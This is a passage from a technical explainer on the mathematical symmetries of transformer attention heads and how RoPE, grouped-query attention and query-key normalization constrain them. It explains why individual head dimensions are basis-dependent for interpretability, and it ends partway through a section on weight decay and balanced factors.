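# The arbitrary basis inside attention heads, and what it means for partitioning, decomposing and comparing heads

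## What does an attention head compute, and which of its weights are free?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, updates those vectors layer by layer, and predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position in the text to another, and a large model has thousands of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithm a network runs by studying its weights and activations, often take the head as their unit of study.

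Each attention head has four weight matrices, which together contain more numbers than are needed to specify the head's function. We can change these matrices in a coordinated way, by rotating or stretching the coordinate system the head uses internally, without changing its output for any possible input. Many claims about the parts of a head therefore depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems the model file contains.

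### From token vectors to a head's output

The vector at position j, written x_j, has d entries. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test case, d is 768. This vector is usually called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

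A head works in a much smaller space. Its head dimension d_h is 64 in GPT-2, and three matrices of size d_h by d map the residual stream into that space:

    query:  q_i = W_Q x_i
    key:    k_j = W_K x_j
    value:  v_j = W_V x_j

Queries and keys meet only in a dot product, which gives a score for how much position i should draw on position j. The head divides the score by the square root of d_h and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. The resulting weights for position i are positive and add up to one:

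    s_ij = q_i^T k_j / √d_h
    A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

In a model that predicts text from left to right, a mask restricts the sum to positions up to and including i. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A fourth matrix W_O, of size d by d_h, maps this average back into the residual stream as the output h_i = W_O r_i.

A layer contains several heads, and the usual textbook formula makes them look more entangled than they are. It stacks the averages r_i from all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from Anthropic that set much of the vocabulary of the field, cut the large matrix into one block per head. The multiplication then becomes a plain sum:

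    output of the layer at position i = W_O^1 r_i^1 + W_O^2 r_i^2 + ...

where the superscripts number the heads. The heads of a layer run side by side, none of them uses another's result, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. One can therefore write down the function of a single head without mentioning its neighbours.

### The two products

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score, and of the value into the output, gives

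    s_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) / √d_h = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / √d_h
    h_i  = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

W_O can move inside the sum because it acts on each vector separately, while the attention weights only mix positions. With the names W_QK = W_Q^T W_K for the query-key product and W_OV = W_O W_V for the value-output product, the whole head fits on one line:

    h_i = Σ_j softmax_j( x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_h ) W_OV x_j

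The head's four stored matrices affect its function only through two d by d products. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that in GPT-2 these products are 768 by 768, but their rank (the number of independent directions they act on) is at most 64. It also notes that common software stores vectors as rows and multiplies by weights on the right, so the same products appear elsewhere as W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O. Everything here uses column vectors.

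In the rewritten form, W_QK is a bilinear form, which takes two vectors and returns a number, and it determines which positions a token attends to. W_OV determines what the head writes after attending to them. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two separately. If one runs an attention-only model, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns held fixed, the model's output scores (its logits) on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues say earlier work had noted much of this algebra, at least implicitly. Their models were deliberately small, with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, but the equation for a single head does not rely on either simplification.

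In practice, models keep each head's two low-rank matrices as four separate factors, which take less memory and computation than the merged form. With GPT-2's dimensions, computing one query and one key takes 98,304 multiplications per token, while applying the full W_QK takes 589,824. Each score then takes 64 multiplications with the separate factors and 768 with the merged matrix.

Two complications need clearing away. Before a head reads the residual stream, the model usually normalizes it, and the equation holds if x stands for the normalized vector. Many models also add a bias vector to each query, key and value. The score, before division by √d_h, then expands to

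    x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + (x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K)

The terms in the brackets do not depend on j. Adding the same constant to all the scores of one position does not change the softmax output, an invariance that *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states alongside the symmetries of the head. The bracket therefore drops out, and the key bias has no effect. The query bias raises or lowers the score of each source token by an amount that does not depend on the query token. The value bias adds the fixed vector W_O b_V to every output, since the attention weights sum to one. The biases therefore contribute two fixed vectors, W_K^T b_Q and W_O b_V, and each is again a product across the head's internal space.

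### Changing the head basis

Take any invertible d_h by d_h matrix M, and write M^-T for the inverse of its transpose. Replace W_K by M W_K and W_Q by M^-T W_Q. The new query-key product is

    (M^-T W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^-1 M W_K = W_Q^T W_K

and every attention score stays as it was. On the value side, take any invertible N, and replace W_V by N W_V and W_O by W_O N^-1:

    (W_O N^-1)(N W_V) = W_O N^-1 N W_V = W_O W_V

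A head basis is the coordinate system in which a head stores its queries and keys, or its values, and these two replacements are changes of head basis. Some papers call them gauge transformations, a physics term for changes of description that don't affect any observable quantity. One can choose M and N independently of each other, and choose a new pair for every head.

The result is now standard. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, proves both halves as short lemmas and concludes that only the combined value-output map is identifiable from attention's output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list both in their survey and add that the heads of a layer can also be reordered. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that reordering only relabels the heads, in finitely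 many ways, whereas M and N vary continuously. Any biases change along with their matrices (b_K becomes M b_K, and so on). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the equality is exact in real arithmetic, with the same mask and with dropout (the random zeroing of activations during training) turned off. On a computer, the two versions may differ by rounding error.

A change of head basis doesn't affect later components, because the head adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream before and after the change. Mohan's introduction to the lemmas correctly says that they hold regardless of normalization and feed-forward layers. After the proofs, however, the paper suggests that normalization layers, feed-forward layers and the final output layer partly or completely break these invariances, which cannot be right for a change of head basis. Operations inside the head, between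 the query or key matrix and the dot product, can restrict the choice of M. The main example is rotary position embedding, which encodes position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that rotary embedding permits a much smaller set of changes.

**Rotations and general invertible matrices.** The invertible d_h by d_h matrices form the general linear group, GL(d_h). It contains the orthogonal group, O(d_h), which consists of the matrices whose transpose equals their inverse, including rotations and reflections. For such a matrix M, M^-T equals M, so the same transformation applies to queries and keys and preserves all lengths and angles. A general invertible matrix may also stretch and shear. It can make the first coordinate of every key ten times larger, provided the first coordinate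 of every query becomes ten times smaller. The dot products between queries and keys are unchanged, but lengths and the angles between keys can change. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (0, 1) are 45 degrees apart. After the stretch they are (10, 1) and (0, 1), about 84 degrees apart, although the head computes the same function as before.

So saying that two keys point in similar directions describes only the stored numbers, unless something else fixes the scale of the axes. Calling a quantity basis-invariant is also ambiguous unless the group is specified. The score between a query and a key is invariant under both O(d_h) and GL(d_h), but the length of a key is invariant only under O(d_h).

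A plain head with full-rank factors has no further freedom. Suppose two pairs of factors, all of rank d_h, have the same product. The rows of W_K span the same subspace as the rows of the product, and so do the rows of the second key matrix W_K'. Hence W_K' = M W_K for exactly one invertible M. Substituting this into the equality of the products gives W_Q^T W_K = W_Q'^T M W_K. Since W_K has full rank, it can be cancelled, which leaves W_Q' = M^-T W_Q. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) uses this fact to derive a similar result for whole attention layers. If the heads' query-key products are all different and no value-output product is zero, then two settings of the weights that compute the same function must have the same products, up to reordering the heads, and their factors differ only by invertible matrices.

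Counting dimensions gives the same result. The query and key matrices for one GPT-2 head hold 98,304 numbers. M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries, which leaves 94,208, the dimension of the set of 768 by 768 matrices of rank 64. So about one in 24 of the dimensions in these weights has no effect on what the head computes. Rotations and reflections account for 2,016 of the 4,096 free dimensions.

The full-rank condition is rarely a problem in practice. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, all the directions of a trained head are numerically present, though far fewer often account for most of its effect. A head below full rank would have more freedom. On these grounds, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, take the two products as the canonical description of a head and stop tracking the factors.

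### What deleting one dimension removes

This matters because people look at individual head dimensions, a natural habit since it works tolerably well elsewhere in the network. In a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons are mixed before the ReLU, a later matrix generally cannot undo the mixing. The dependable symmetries that Zhao and colleagues list for such layers are reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a positive factor, neither of which mixes neurons. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with the coordinate axes. Queries, keys and values have no privileged basis. The head's only nonlinearity is the softmax, which acts on the scores, and the dot product that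 produces those scores has already eliminated the head's internal coordinates. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it does not really make sense to read the individual dimensions of a query, key or value as if they were neurons.

We can check this by hand with a residual stream and a head that each have two dimensions. We write matrices row by row, with a semicolon between rows. The original weights are W_Q = (1, 0; 0, 1) and W_K = (2, 0; 0, 1). We change the head basis with M = (1, 1; 0, 1), whose inverse transpose is (1, 0; -1, 1). We then delete the second head coordinate in both the original and transformed versions by removing the second row of each query and key matrix.

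| | Original head basis | After the change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; -1, 1) |
| W_K | (2, 0; 0, 1) | (2, 1; 0, 1) |
| W_QK | (2, 0; 0, 1) | (2, 0; 0, 1) |
| W_QK without head coordinate 2 | (2, 0; 0, 0) | (2, 1; 0, 0) |

The two heads compute the same function until coordinate 2 is deleted from each. Suppose a token (1, 0) can attend to two source tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The intact head gives them scores of 2 and 0 before the division by √2, which puts about 80% of the attention on a. Deleting coordinate 2 in the original basis changes nothing for this token. Deleting it in the other basis raises the score of b from 0 to 1, and the share of a falls to about 67%. An experimenter with the original weights would correctly report that dimension 2 is irrelevant here, while one with the other weights would correctly report that it suppresses attention to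 b.

The shear in M is not to blame. Rotating the original head basis by 45 degrees and deleting the second coordinate leaves (1, -0.5; -1, 0.5), which is different again. In general the query-key product is a sum with one term per head coordinate:

    W_QK = Σ_r (row r of W_Q)^T (row r of W_K)

Deleting a coordinate removes its term from the sum. For a full-rank head, a change of basis that only reorders or rescales the coordinates keeps the same terms. Any other change of basis gives different terms with the same sum. "Dimension 2 of this head" therefore refers to a row of the stored weights, not to a part of the function.

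### Partitioning, decomposing and comparing

Three practical questions follow, and interpretability researchers run into all of them.

A common way to find modules in a network is to treat it as a graph, with weights as links, and look for groups of units with strong links within groups and weak links between them. When this method is applied to a head's internal dimensions, the result can depend on the basis. In the original basis of the small example, head coordinate 1 connects only to the first residual dimension and head coordinate 2 only to the second, which makes two separate modules. In the second basis, both head coordinates connect to both residual dimensions, even though the head computes the same function. Anyone who claims that a head is modular therefore needs to explain why the basis that shows the modules matters.

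The sum over head coordinates is one of infinitely many ways to break a head's W_QK into simple terms. The singular value decomposition selects one by a fixed mathematical rule. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits W_Q and W_K into learned rank-one pieces (a rank-one matrix is a single column times a single row), and every pairing of a query piece with a key piece contributes a term to W_QK. Even if a decomposition reproduces W_QK perfectly, its terms may not be real units of the computation.

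Each head in a model has its own head basis, so comparing two heads' key matrices entry by entry compares unrelated coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticizes published comparisons on these grounds, because they take the cosine similarity of vectors in different heads' internal coordinates. It is safer to compare the subspaces of the residual stream from which heads read their keys, because the rows of M W_K span the same subspace as the rows of W_K. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), for example, compares heads through their weight subspaces. Even this is unreliable between two separately trained models, because the residual stream has no privileged basis either. The two models' d by d products may be in unrelated coordinate systems, so Theus and colleagues have to estimate a rotation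 from one residual stream to the other before they can match heads by their products.

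## How much of this freedom remains in real architectures?

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves that, for nearly all weights, plain attention has no freedom beyond the changes of head basis derived so far and the reordering of heads. But many current models encode position inside the head, share one set of keys among several heads, or normalize the queries and keys. These choices reduce the query-key freedom, in some models to almost nothing, but none of them gives the values a preferred basis.

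### The exact symmetries of plain attention

If two attention layers with H heads each produce the same output for every input sequence of every length, the theorem implies that their weights differ only in the order of the heads and by one M and one N per head. This holds when each head's query-key and value-output products have rank d_h, which requires d_h to be no larger than d, and no two heads in the same layer have the same query-key product.

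The proof depends on the fact that heads with different query-key products cannot cancel one another. For plain attention, a short argument shows why. Take a text that consists of one token with vector y followed by n copies of a token with vector x, and look at the last position. For head h, write A_h for W_QK/√d_h, B_h for W_OV, and z for y − x. All copies of x get the same score, so the share of attention on y is

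    1 / (1 + n c_h),   with c_h = exp(-x^T A_h z)

and the head's output is B_h x + B_h z / (1 + n c_h). Now suppose the outputs of all the heads add up to zero for every n. As n grows, the second term shrinks to nothing, so the vectors B_h x must add up to zero on their own. That leaves

    Σ_h B_h z / (1 + n c_h) = 0   for n = 1, 2, 3, ...

The left side is a ratio of polynomials in n, so if it is zero at infinitely many points, it is zero wherever it is defined, including at negative and fractional n. Suppose the c_h all differ. If B_h z were nonzero for some head h, that head's term would grow without limit near n = −1/c_h while the other terms stayed finite, and the sum could not be zero. So B_h z must be zero for every head. When the A_h are all different, almost any choice of x and z gives different c_h, so every B_h is zero.

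To prove the theorem from this, we subtract one layer's output from the other's, which gives a sum of 2H heads that always equals zero. Heads with equal query-key products combine into a single term, and each resulting term must be zero. Every head in one layer must therefore have a partner in the other with the same W_QK and W_OV. M and N then follow from the uniqueness of full-rank factors.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) numerically checks the reordering part of this freedom on a layer with two heads of width four. There are 40,320 ways to permute the eight internal coordinates, with the same permutation applied to queries, keys and values. The output stayed the same for exactly the 1,152 permutations that keep each head's coordinates together.

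The conditions exclude some real cases. If two heads have the same query-key product, only the sum of their value-output products matters. Theus and colleagues use this to split one head into two that attend identically, with a share α of W_OV in one and 1 − α in the other, which no change of head basis can do. A head whose W_OV is zero can have any W_QK without affecting the output. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general situation in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* with the function f(x) = abx. When ab is not zero, multiplying a by some c and dividing b by c reaches every equivalent pair of parameters. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but no such rescaling connects them. They call a symmetry group maximal if it accounts for all equivalences outside an exceptional set of this kind, defined by polynomial equations.

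Tran, Vo and colleagues argue that the conditions hold in practice because models start from random weights. This is a good reason to expect that the conditions don't fail exactly, but they could still come close to failing. For example, in a head that writes almost nothing, even a drastic change to W_QK hardly affects the model.

### Counting the free directions

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, with d_h = 64. Each head has one change of basis for its queries and keys and another for its values, so the counts are

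    rotations only:           144 × 2 × (64 × 63 / 2) = 580,608
    all invertible matrices:  144 × 2 × 64²           = 1,179,648

Papers count this freedom in both ways. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, for example, gives the query-key freedom as O(d_h) because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys. This leaves out the paired stretches, so the larger count is the right one for a plain head.

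A layer has 4Hd·d_h attention weights and 2H·d_h² free directions, so the free share is d_h/(2d). In the usual design, where d = H·d_h, this equals 1/(2H). For GPT-2, which has 28.3 million attention weights, the share is one in 24, the same as for a single head's query and key weights. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, derives the formula and points out that half the query and key parameters would be redundant in a single head as wide as the residual stream. Morrow suggests that part of the benefit attributed to multiple heads may come from having fewer redundant parameters. The paper's experiments, on a small character-level model, check the algebra but do not test that suggestion.

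The discussion so far treats one attention layer as a function of arbitrary input vectors, but a whole model has further symmetries. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, prove a list of them for complete language models, including a reordering of the residual stream's coordinates that is applied through every layer. They note that the list is incomplete, since one can also move scale factors from a normalization layer into the weights that follow it. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean from every vector, so once its gains are merged into the weights, a head's input has no component along the all-ones direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to a row of W_K then changes W_QK without changing the model. These changes act on the residual side of the matrices and are separate from the head basis.

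### Rotary position embedding

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The original transformer did the same with fixed sine and cosine values. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding position vectors does not change the symmetries of attention, because it only shifts the input.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) works inside the head. It groups the d_h coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs, and at position i it rotates pair p by the angle iθ_p. In the standard form the frequencies θ_p run from 1 down to about 0.0001 radians per token. If R(i) is the matrix that performs all these rotations at once, the score becomes

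    s_ij = (R(i) W_Q x_i)^T (R(j) W_K x_j) / √d_h
         = x_i^T W_Q^T R(j - i) W_K x_j / √d_h

A RoPE head therefore has a different query-key matrix for every offset t = j − i, W_QK(t) = W_Q^T R(t) W_K. The plain product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K applies only at offset zero, when a token attends to itself. Tran, Bui and colleagues observe that even then only the symmetric part of W_QK affects the score, because the same vector multiplies it on both sides.

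Two heads with the same W_QK can thus behave differently. Take a head with two dimensions in which W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix, and change its basis with M = (2, 0; 0, 0.5). W_K becomes (2, 0; 0, 0.5), W_Q becomes (0.5, 0; 0, 2), and their product is still the identity. But at an offset where R rotates the pair of dimensions by 90 degrees, W_QK(t) changes from (0, -1; 1, 0) to (0, -0.25; 4, 0). The score between a query token (0, 1) and a source token (1, 0), before the division by √2, rises from 1 to 4.

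**Which changes survive.** Suppose two sets of full-rank weights give the same W_QK(t) at every nonzero offset. Comparing row spaces, as for the plain head, gives W_K' = M W_K and W_Q' = L W_Q for some invertible M and L. After cancelling the weights, what remains is

    L^T R(t) M = R(t)   for every offset t

Solving this for L^T gives R(t) M^-1 R(-t). Substituting that into the equation for offset t + 1 gives R(1) M = M R(1). So M must commute with the single-step rotation R(1), and L is then M^-T as before.

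The 2 by 2 block M_pq of M, which maps pair q into pair p, must satisfy R_p M_pq = M_pq R_q, where R_p is the rotation by θ_p. A nonzero solution requires the two rotations to share an eigenvalue, and rotations by different angles between 0 and 180 degrees share none, so all blocks between different pairs are zero. Within a pair, the 2 by 2 matrices that commute with a rotation are those of the form (a, -b; b, a), each of which is a rotation combined with a scaling. The change of weights therefore multiplies a pair's keys by some factor, divides its queries by the same factor, and rotates both by the same angle.

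That leaves two free numbers per pair, or d_h in total, compared with d_h² for the plain head. A head with 64 dimensions goes from 4,096 free query-key directions to 64. *Power law graph attention* (2026) notes that the algebra is classical and credits earlier work with connecting it to RoPE. Showing that different heads still cannot cancel is harder. The argument with repeated tokens fails because copies of x at different positions no longer get the same score. Tran, Bui and colleagues instead clear the softmax denominators and study the resulting sums of exponentials. They conclude that for generic weights a RoPE layer has no other symmetries.

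The restriction would loosen if several pairs shared a frequency. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that one could mix m such pairs through any invertible m by m complex matrix, a family with 2m² real dimensions. Coordinates that a model does not rotate keep their full general linear freedom, as do whole layers without position encoding. In the standard form no two frequencies are equal, but the slowest ones are close. With d_h = 64, the last two pairs turn by about 10.2 and 7.6 degrees over 1,000 tokens. Mixing these two pairs moderately hardly changes the scores over short distances, although under the theorem this gives a different function.

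**What RoPE fixes.** The frequency pairs are now parts of the function. Let W_Qp and W_Kp be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to pair p, and let J be the quarter turn (0, -1; 1, 0). Then

    W_QK(t) = Σ_p [ cos(tθ_p) W_Qp^T W_Kp + sin(tθ_p) W_Qp^T J W_Kp ]

Because the frequencies differ, scores at enough offsets determine every matrix in this sum. Removing a whole pair has the same effect in every permitted basis, but the effect of removing one coordinate of a pair depends on the basis, since a rotation can still mix the two. The contribution of "rotary pair 5" to a head's attention is therefore a property of the function the head computes, unlike the contribution of dimension 5 of a GPT-2 key, which changes with the choice of basis.

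RoPE does not restrict the value side. Its rotation sits between W_Q and W_K, and only the weighted average over positions comes between W_V and W_O, so every N in GL(d_h) remains available. This difference affects model compression. *GaugeQuant* (2026) stores weights and activations with fewer bits, which works better in a basis without extreme values. It learns a rotation for the values but not for the queries and keys, because RoPE allows them only one angle per pair of dimensions, which is too little freedom to remove the outliers.

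Tran, Bui and colleagues also claim that RoPE attention represents a strictly larger class of functions than plain attention, and they offer this as a reason for its popularity. The RoPE class is larger only in dimension and doesn't contain the plain class. A plain head can give scores that depend on the tokens but not on the distance between them. With the standard frequencies, a RoPE head can do this at all offsets only if its scores are zero. The symmetry count doesn't show whether the extra dimensions help a model predict text.

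### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory during text generation. Changing the basis of the shared keys by M requires changing every query head in the group by M^-T. Similarly, changing the basis of the shared values by N requires changing each of the group's output matrices by N^-1. A layer with G groups therefore has G independent choices of M and G of N, whereas plain attention with H heads has H of each.

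*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves the query-key half as a lemma about rotations, and treats multi-query attention, where all heads share one key matrix, as the case G = 1. Morrow states it for general invertible matrices. Grouping adds no new freedom, because a grouped layer is an ordinary multi-head layer in which some key and value matrices are equal. The theorem for plain attention gives each query head its own M, but the query heads in one group must all produce the same new key matrix, and with full-rank keys this makes their M equal. Reordering is also more limited, since one can reorder the heads within a group or exchange whole groups, but generally not move a single head into another group.

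With both RoPE and GQA, each group keeps one rotation and one scaling per coordinate pair. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) uses the simplest of these transformations, which multiplies all the queries of a group by c and divides its keys by c. The paper confirms that this remains an exact symmetry in a Llama-style block with GQA, RoPE and a normalized residual stream.

Sharing keys gives the query heads in a group a common coordinate system. If two of these heads produce parallel queries in one basis, their queries are parallel in every basis, which isn't true of heads with separate keys. A general M can still change the angle between queries that aren't parallel.

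### Normalized queries and keys

Some models rescale each query and key to a fixed length before the dot product. In the simplest version, without learned gains or RoPE, the score is √d_h times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

    s_ij = √d_h · x_i^T W_QK x_j / √( x_i^T W_Q^T W_Q x_i · x_j^T W_K^T W_K x_j )

The denominator contains the lengths of the query and the key, which depend on W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K. Neither matrix is a function of W_QK, so W_QK alone no longer determines the attention pattern.

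The previous section multiplied the first key coordinate by ten and divided the first query coordinate by ten. For the query (1, 1) and the keys (1, 1) and (0, 1), this leaves the dot products at 2 and 1. With normalization, the scores are cosines, and the same change moves them from 1 and 0.71 to 0.20 and 0.995, so the head attends more to the second token instead of the first.

A change of basis has to preserve all these cosines, which leaves only a shared rotation or reflection O, with separate overall scales:

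    W_Q → a O W_Q,   W_K → c O W_K,   with a, c > 0

In a plain head, a must equal 1/c. Here the normalization removes both scales, so a and c are independent, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With d_h = 64, there are 2,018 free directions. Lengths within a head are comparable up to one common factor, and the angle between two keys is a property of the function. If the model applies RoPE after the normalization, O must also commute with the rotations, leaving only the two scales and one angle per pair of coordinates.

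Normalization layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, notes that these gains further restrict the transformations one can absorb into the weights. Without RoPE, the numerator becomes Σ_r g_r h_r q_r k_r, where g_r and h_r are the query and key gains of coordinate r. If the products g_r h_r all differ in absolute value, the only rotations or reflections that preserve this sum are sign flips of single coordinates. With RoPE, a pair can still rotate freely if its two query gains are equal and its two key gains are equal. Otherwise one can only flip the sign of the whole pair. Nothing in training makes the gains exactly equal, so the only continuous freedom left is in the overall scales.

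*WUSH-KV* points out that allowing the gains themselves to change may admit more transformations. With RoPE, a quarter turn of a pair becomes possible if its two gains swap places, and a factor can move from a pair's query gains to its key gains. Neither change restores continuous rotations of the weights. In such a model, the individual coordinates of queries and keys form a privileged basis in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, although only weakly when the gains are nearly equal.

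### Biases

Biases do not restrict the choice of head basis, but some of them are redundant in their own right. In a plain head the softmax cancels the key bias, as the expansion of the score showed. Morrow trained small GPT-style models with several optimizer settings and found the gradient on the key biases numerically zero throughout, while the query biases had small gradients that were not. The value biases do have an effect, but only through a sum. A layer adds the fixed vector

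    b_O + Σ_h W_O^h b_V^h

to every position, so the output bias b_O could do the work of all the value biases. In GPT-2 this makes 768 key biases and 768 value biases per layer superfluous.

The key bias no longer cancels once the head uses RoPE. The model rotates the bias with the rest of the key, so the score gains the term (W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T R(j − i) b_K, which varies with the position j of the source token. Part of this term, b_Q^T R(j − i) b_K, makes the head favor certain distances regardless of the tokens involved. The key bias also affects the score under query-key normalization, because it changes the length by which the model divides the key. Neither complication arises in the four RoPE models that *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* examines (Mistral-7B, TinyLlama-1.1B and two sizes of SmolLM2), because none of them has biases.

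### The designs side by side

The table gives the number of continuous free directions in one layer for generic weights, leaving out biases and holding any normalization gains fixed. The figures are for 64 query heads, 8 groups and d_h = 128.

| Design | Query-key side | Value-output side |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-head attention | H·d_h² = 1,048,576 | H·d_h² = 1,048,576 |
| RoPE | H·d_h = 8,192 | H·d_h² = 1,048,576 |
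| GQA | G·d_h² = 131,072 | G·d_h² = 131,072 |
| GQA and RoPE | G·d_h = 1,024 | G·d_h² = 131,072 |
| GQA, RoPE and query-key normalization, equal gains | G·d_h/2 + G + H = 584 | G·d_h² = 131,072 |
| GQA, RoPE and query-key normalization, unequal gains | G + H = 72 | G·d_h² = 131,072 |

GPT-2 belongs in the first row, though its dimensions are smaller than those used here. Llama-2-70B has the dimensions used here and belongs in the fourth row. Morrow gives 131,072 as Llama-2-70B's query-key count with both RoPE and GQA, but that is the figure for GQA alone. Morrow's formula for the combination, G·d_h, gives 1,024.

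Across the two sides, each layer of Llama-2-70B has 132,096 free directions among roughly 151 million attention weights, or less than 0.09%. This small share understates the problem for interpretation. Each group's values account for 16,384 of those directions, enough to replace the group's 128 value coordinates with any other 128 independent combinations of them, so a single value dimension in Llama-2-70B has no more meaning than one in GPT-2.

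## Does training single out a basis inside the head?

A plain attention head could store the same function in many different bases, and training produces one of them. If the optimizer tends to align useful features with the coordinate axes, it could make sense to read the individual stored dimensions of a key or value, even though the attention formula gives no reason to.

Training could single out a basis in two senses. The result of training could depend on the basis in which a head starts, or the coordinates of the finished head could carry meaning, so that dimension 2 of its keys, for example, stands for something in a way that a random mixture of dimensions does not. Dependence on the starting basis is much easier to establish, and it does not imply that the coordinates are meaningful.

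Multiplying a head's key matrix by ten and dividing its query matrix by ten leaves the head's function unchanged but alters how plain gradient descent trains it. The gradient for the key matrix becomes ten times smaller while the matrix is ten times larger. Relative to the size of each matrix, one step therefore moves the key matrix a hundredth as far as before and the query matrix a hundred times as far. Training from the original and rescaled weights will generally produce different models, but that difference doesn't show that the factor of ten gave the key dimensions a meaning.

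### What gradient descent keeps fixed

Gradient flow is the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let G be the d by d matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of W_QK. Since the loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, the chain rule gives

    dW_Q/dt = -W_K G^T
    dW_K/dt = -W_Q G

Now take the Gram matrices W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T, which contain the dot products between the rows of each factor. Both change at the same rate:

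    d(W_Q W_Q^T)/dt = -(W_K G^T W_Q^T + W_Q G W_K^T) = d(W_K W_K^T)/dt

Their difference, C = W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T, therefore stays constant throughout training. The same calculation for the value and output weights shows that W_V W_V^T − W_O^T W_O stays constant too. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove that for a single plain head with generic weights and sequences of more than two tokens, every quantity that gradient flow conserves is locally a function of these two matrices. In multi-head attention, each head conserves its own pair, but Marcotte et al. leave open whether other quantities are also conserved.

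The argument adapts to other attention designs. With grouped queries, the sum of the group's query Gram matrices replaces W_Q W_Q^T. With RoPE, only one number per coordinate pair remains on the query-key side, which is the squared norm of the pair's query rows minus that of its key rows.

For d_h = 64, C is a symmetric matrix with 2,080 independent entries. GL(64) also has 2,080 dimensions after removing the 2,016 for rotations. The two counts match because gradient flow conserves one number for each independent way to stretch the head basis. The rotational symmetry instead makes the gradient perpendicular to any direction that only rotates the basis, so gradient flow never moves in those directions.

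C is symmetric, so its eigenvectors could be said to single out a basis in head space. That basis cannot contain any information about the training data, because C keeps the value it had at the start of training, when the weights were random.

Real training takes finite steps. If g_Q and g_K are the gradients of the loss with respect to the two factors and τ is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes C by exactly τ²(g_Q g_Q^T − g_K g_K^T), because the terms proportional to τ cancel. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. Marcotte and colleagues show that the expected drift in C under SGD is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the bound. Their proof assumes that the average squared gradient stays bounded during training, which they acknowledge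 is not generally true of deep networks.

### Weight decay removes the stretches but not the rotations

Most training recipes also shrink the weights a little at every step. The classic method is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. This penalty does depend on the head basis, so we can ask which basis makes it smallest.

Write A for W_Q W_Q^T and B for W_K W_K^T. The penalty on the two factors is then proportional to trace(A) + trace(B). Any change of basis consists of a symmetric stretch followed by a rotation, and the rotation does not affect the sum of squares. So it is enough to follow the stretches M = e^{sS}, where S is symmetric and s says how far to go:

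    penalty(s) = trace(A e^{-2sS}) + trace(B e^{2sS})
    slope at s = 0:  2 trace(S (B − A))

For a full-rank head, this function curves upward for every nonzero S, so a point where the slope is zero in all directions is the minimum. This happens only if A = B. Factors with equal Gram matrices are called balanced, and they have the smallest sum of squared weights for a given W_QK.

In the original basis of the two-dimensional head from the first section, W_Q = (1, 0; 0, 1) and W_K = (2, 0; 0, 1), and their squared entries add up to 7. After the shear they add up to 9. If both matrices are (√2, 0; 0, 1), the product is still (2, 0; 0, 1) and the sum is 6, the lowest possible for that product. Rotating both balanced factors by 45 degrees leaves the sum at 6.

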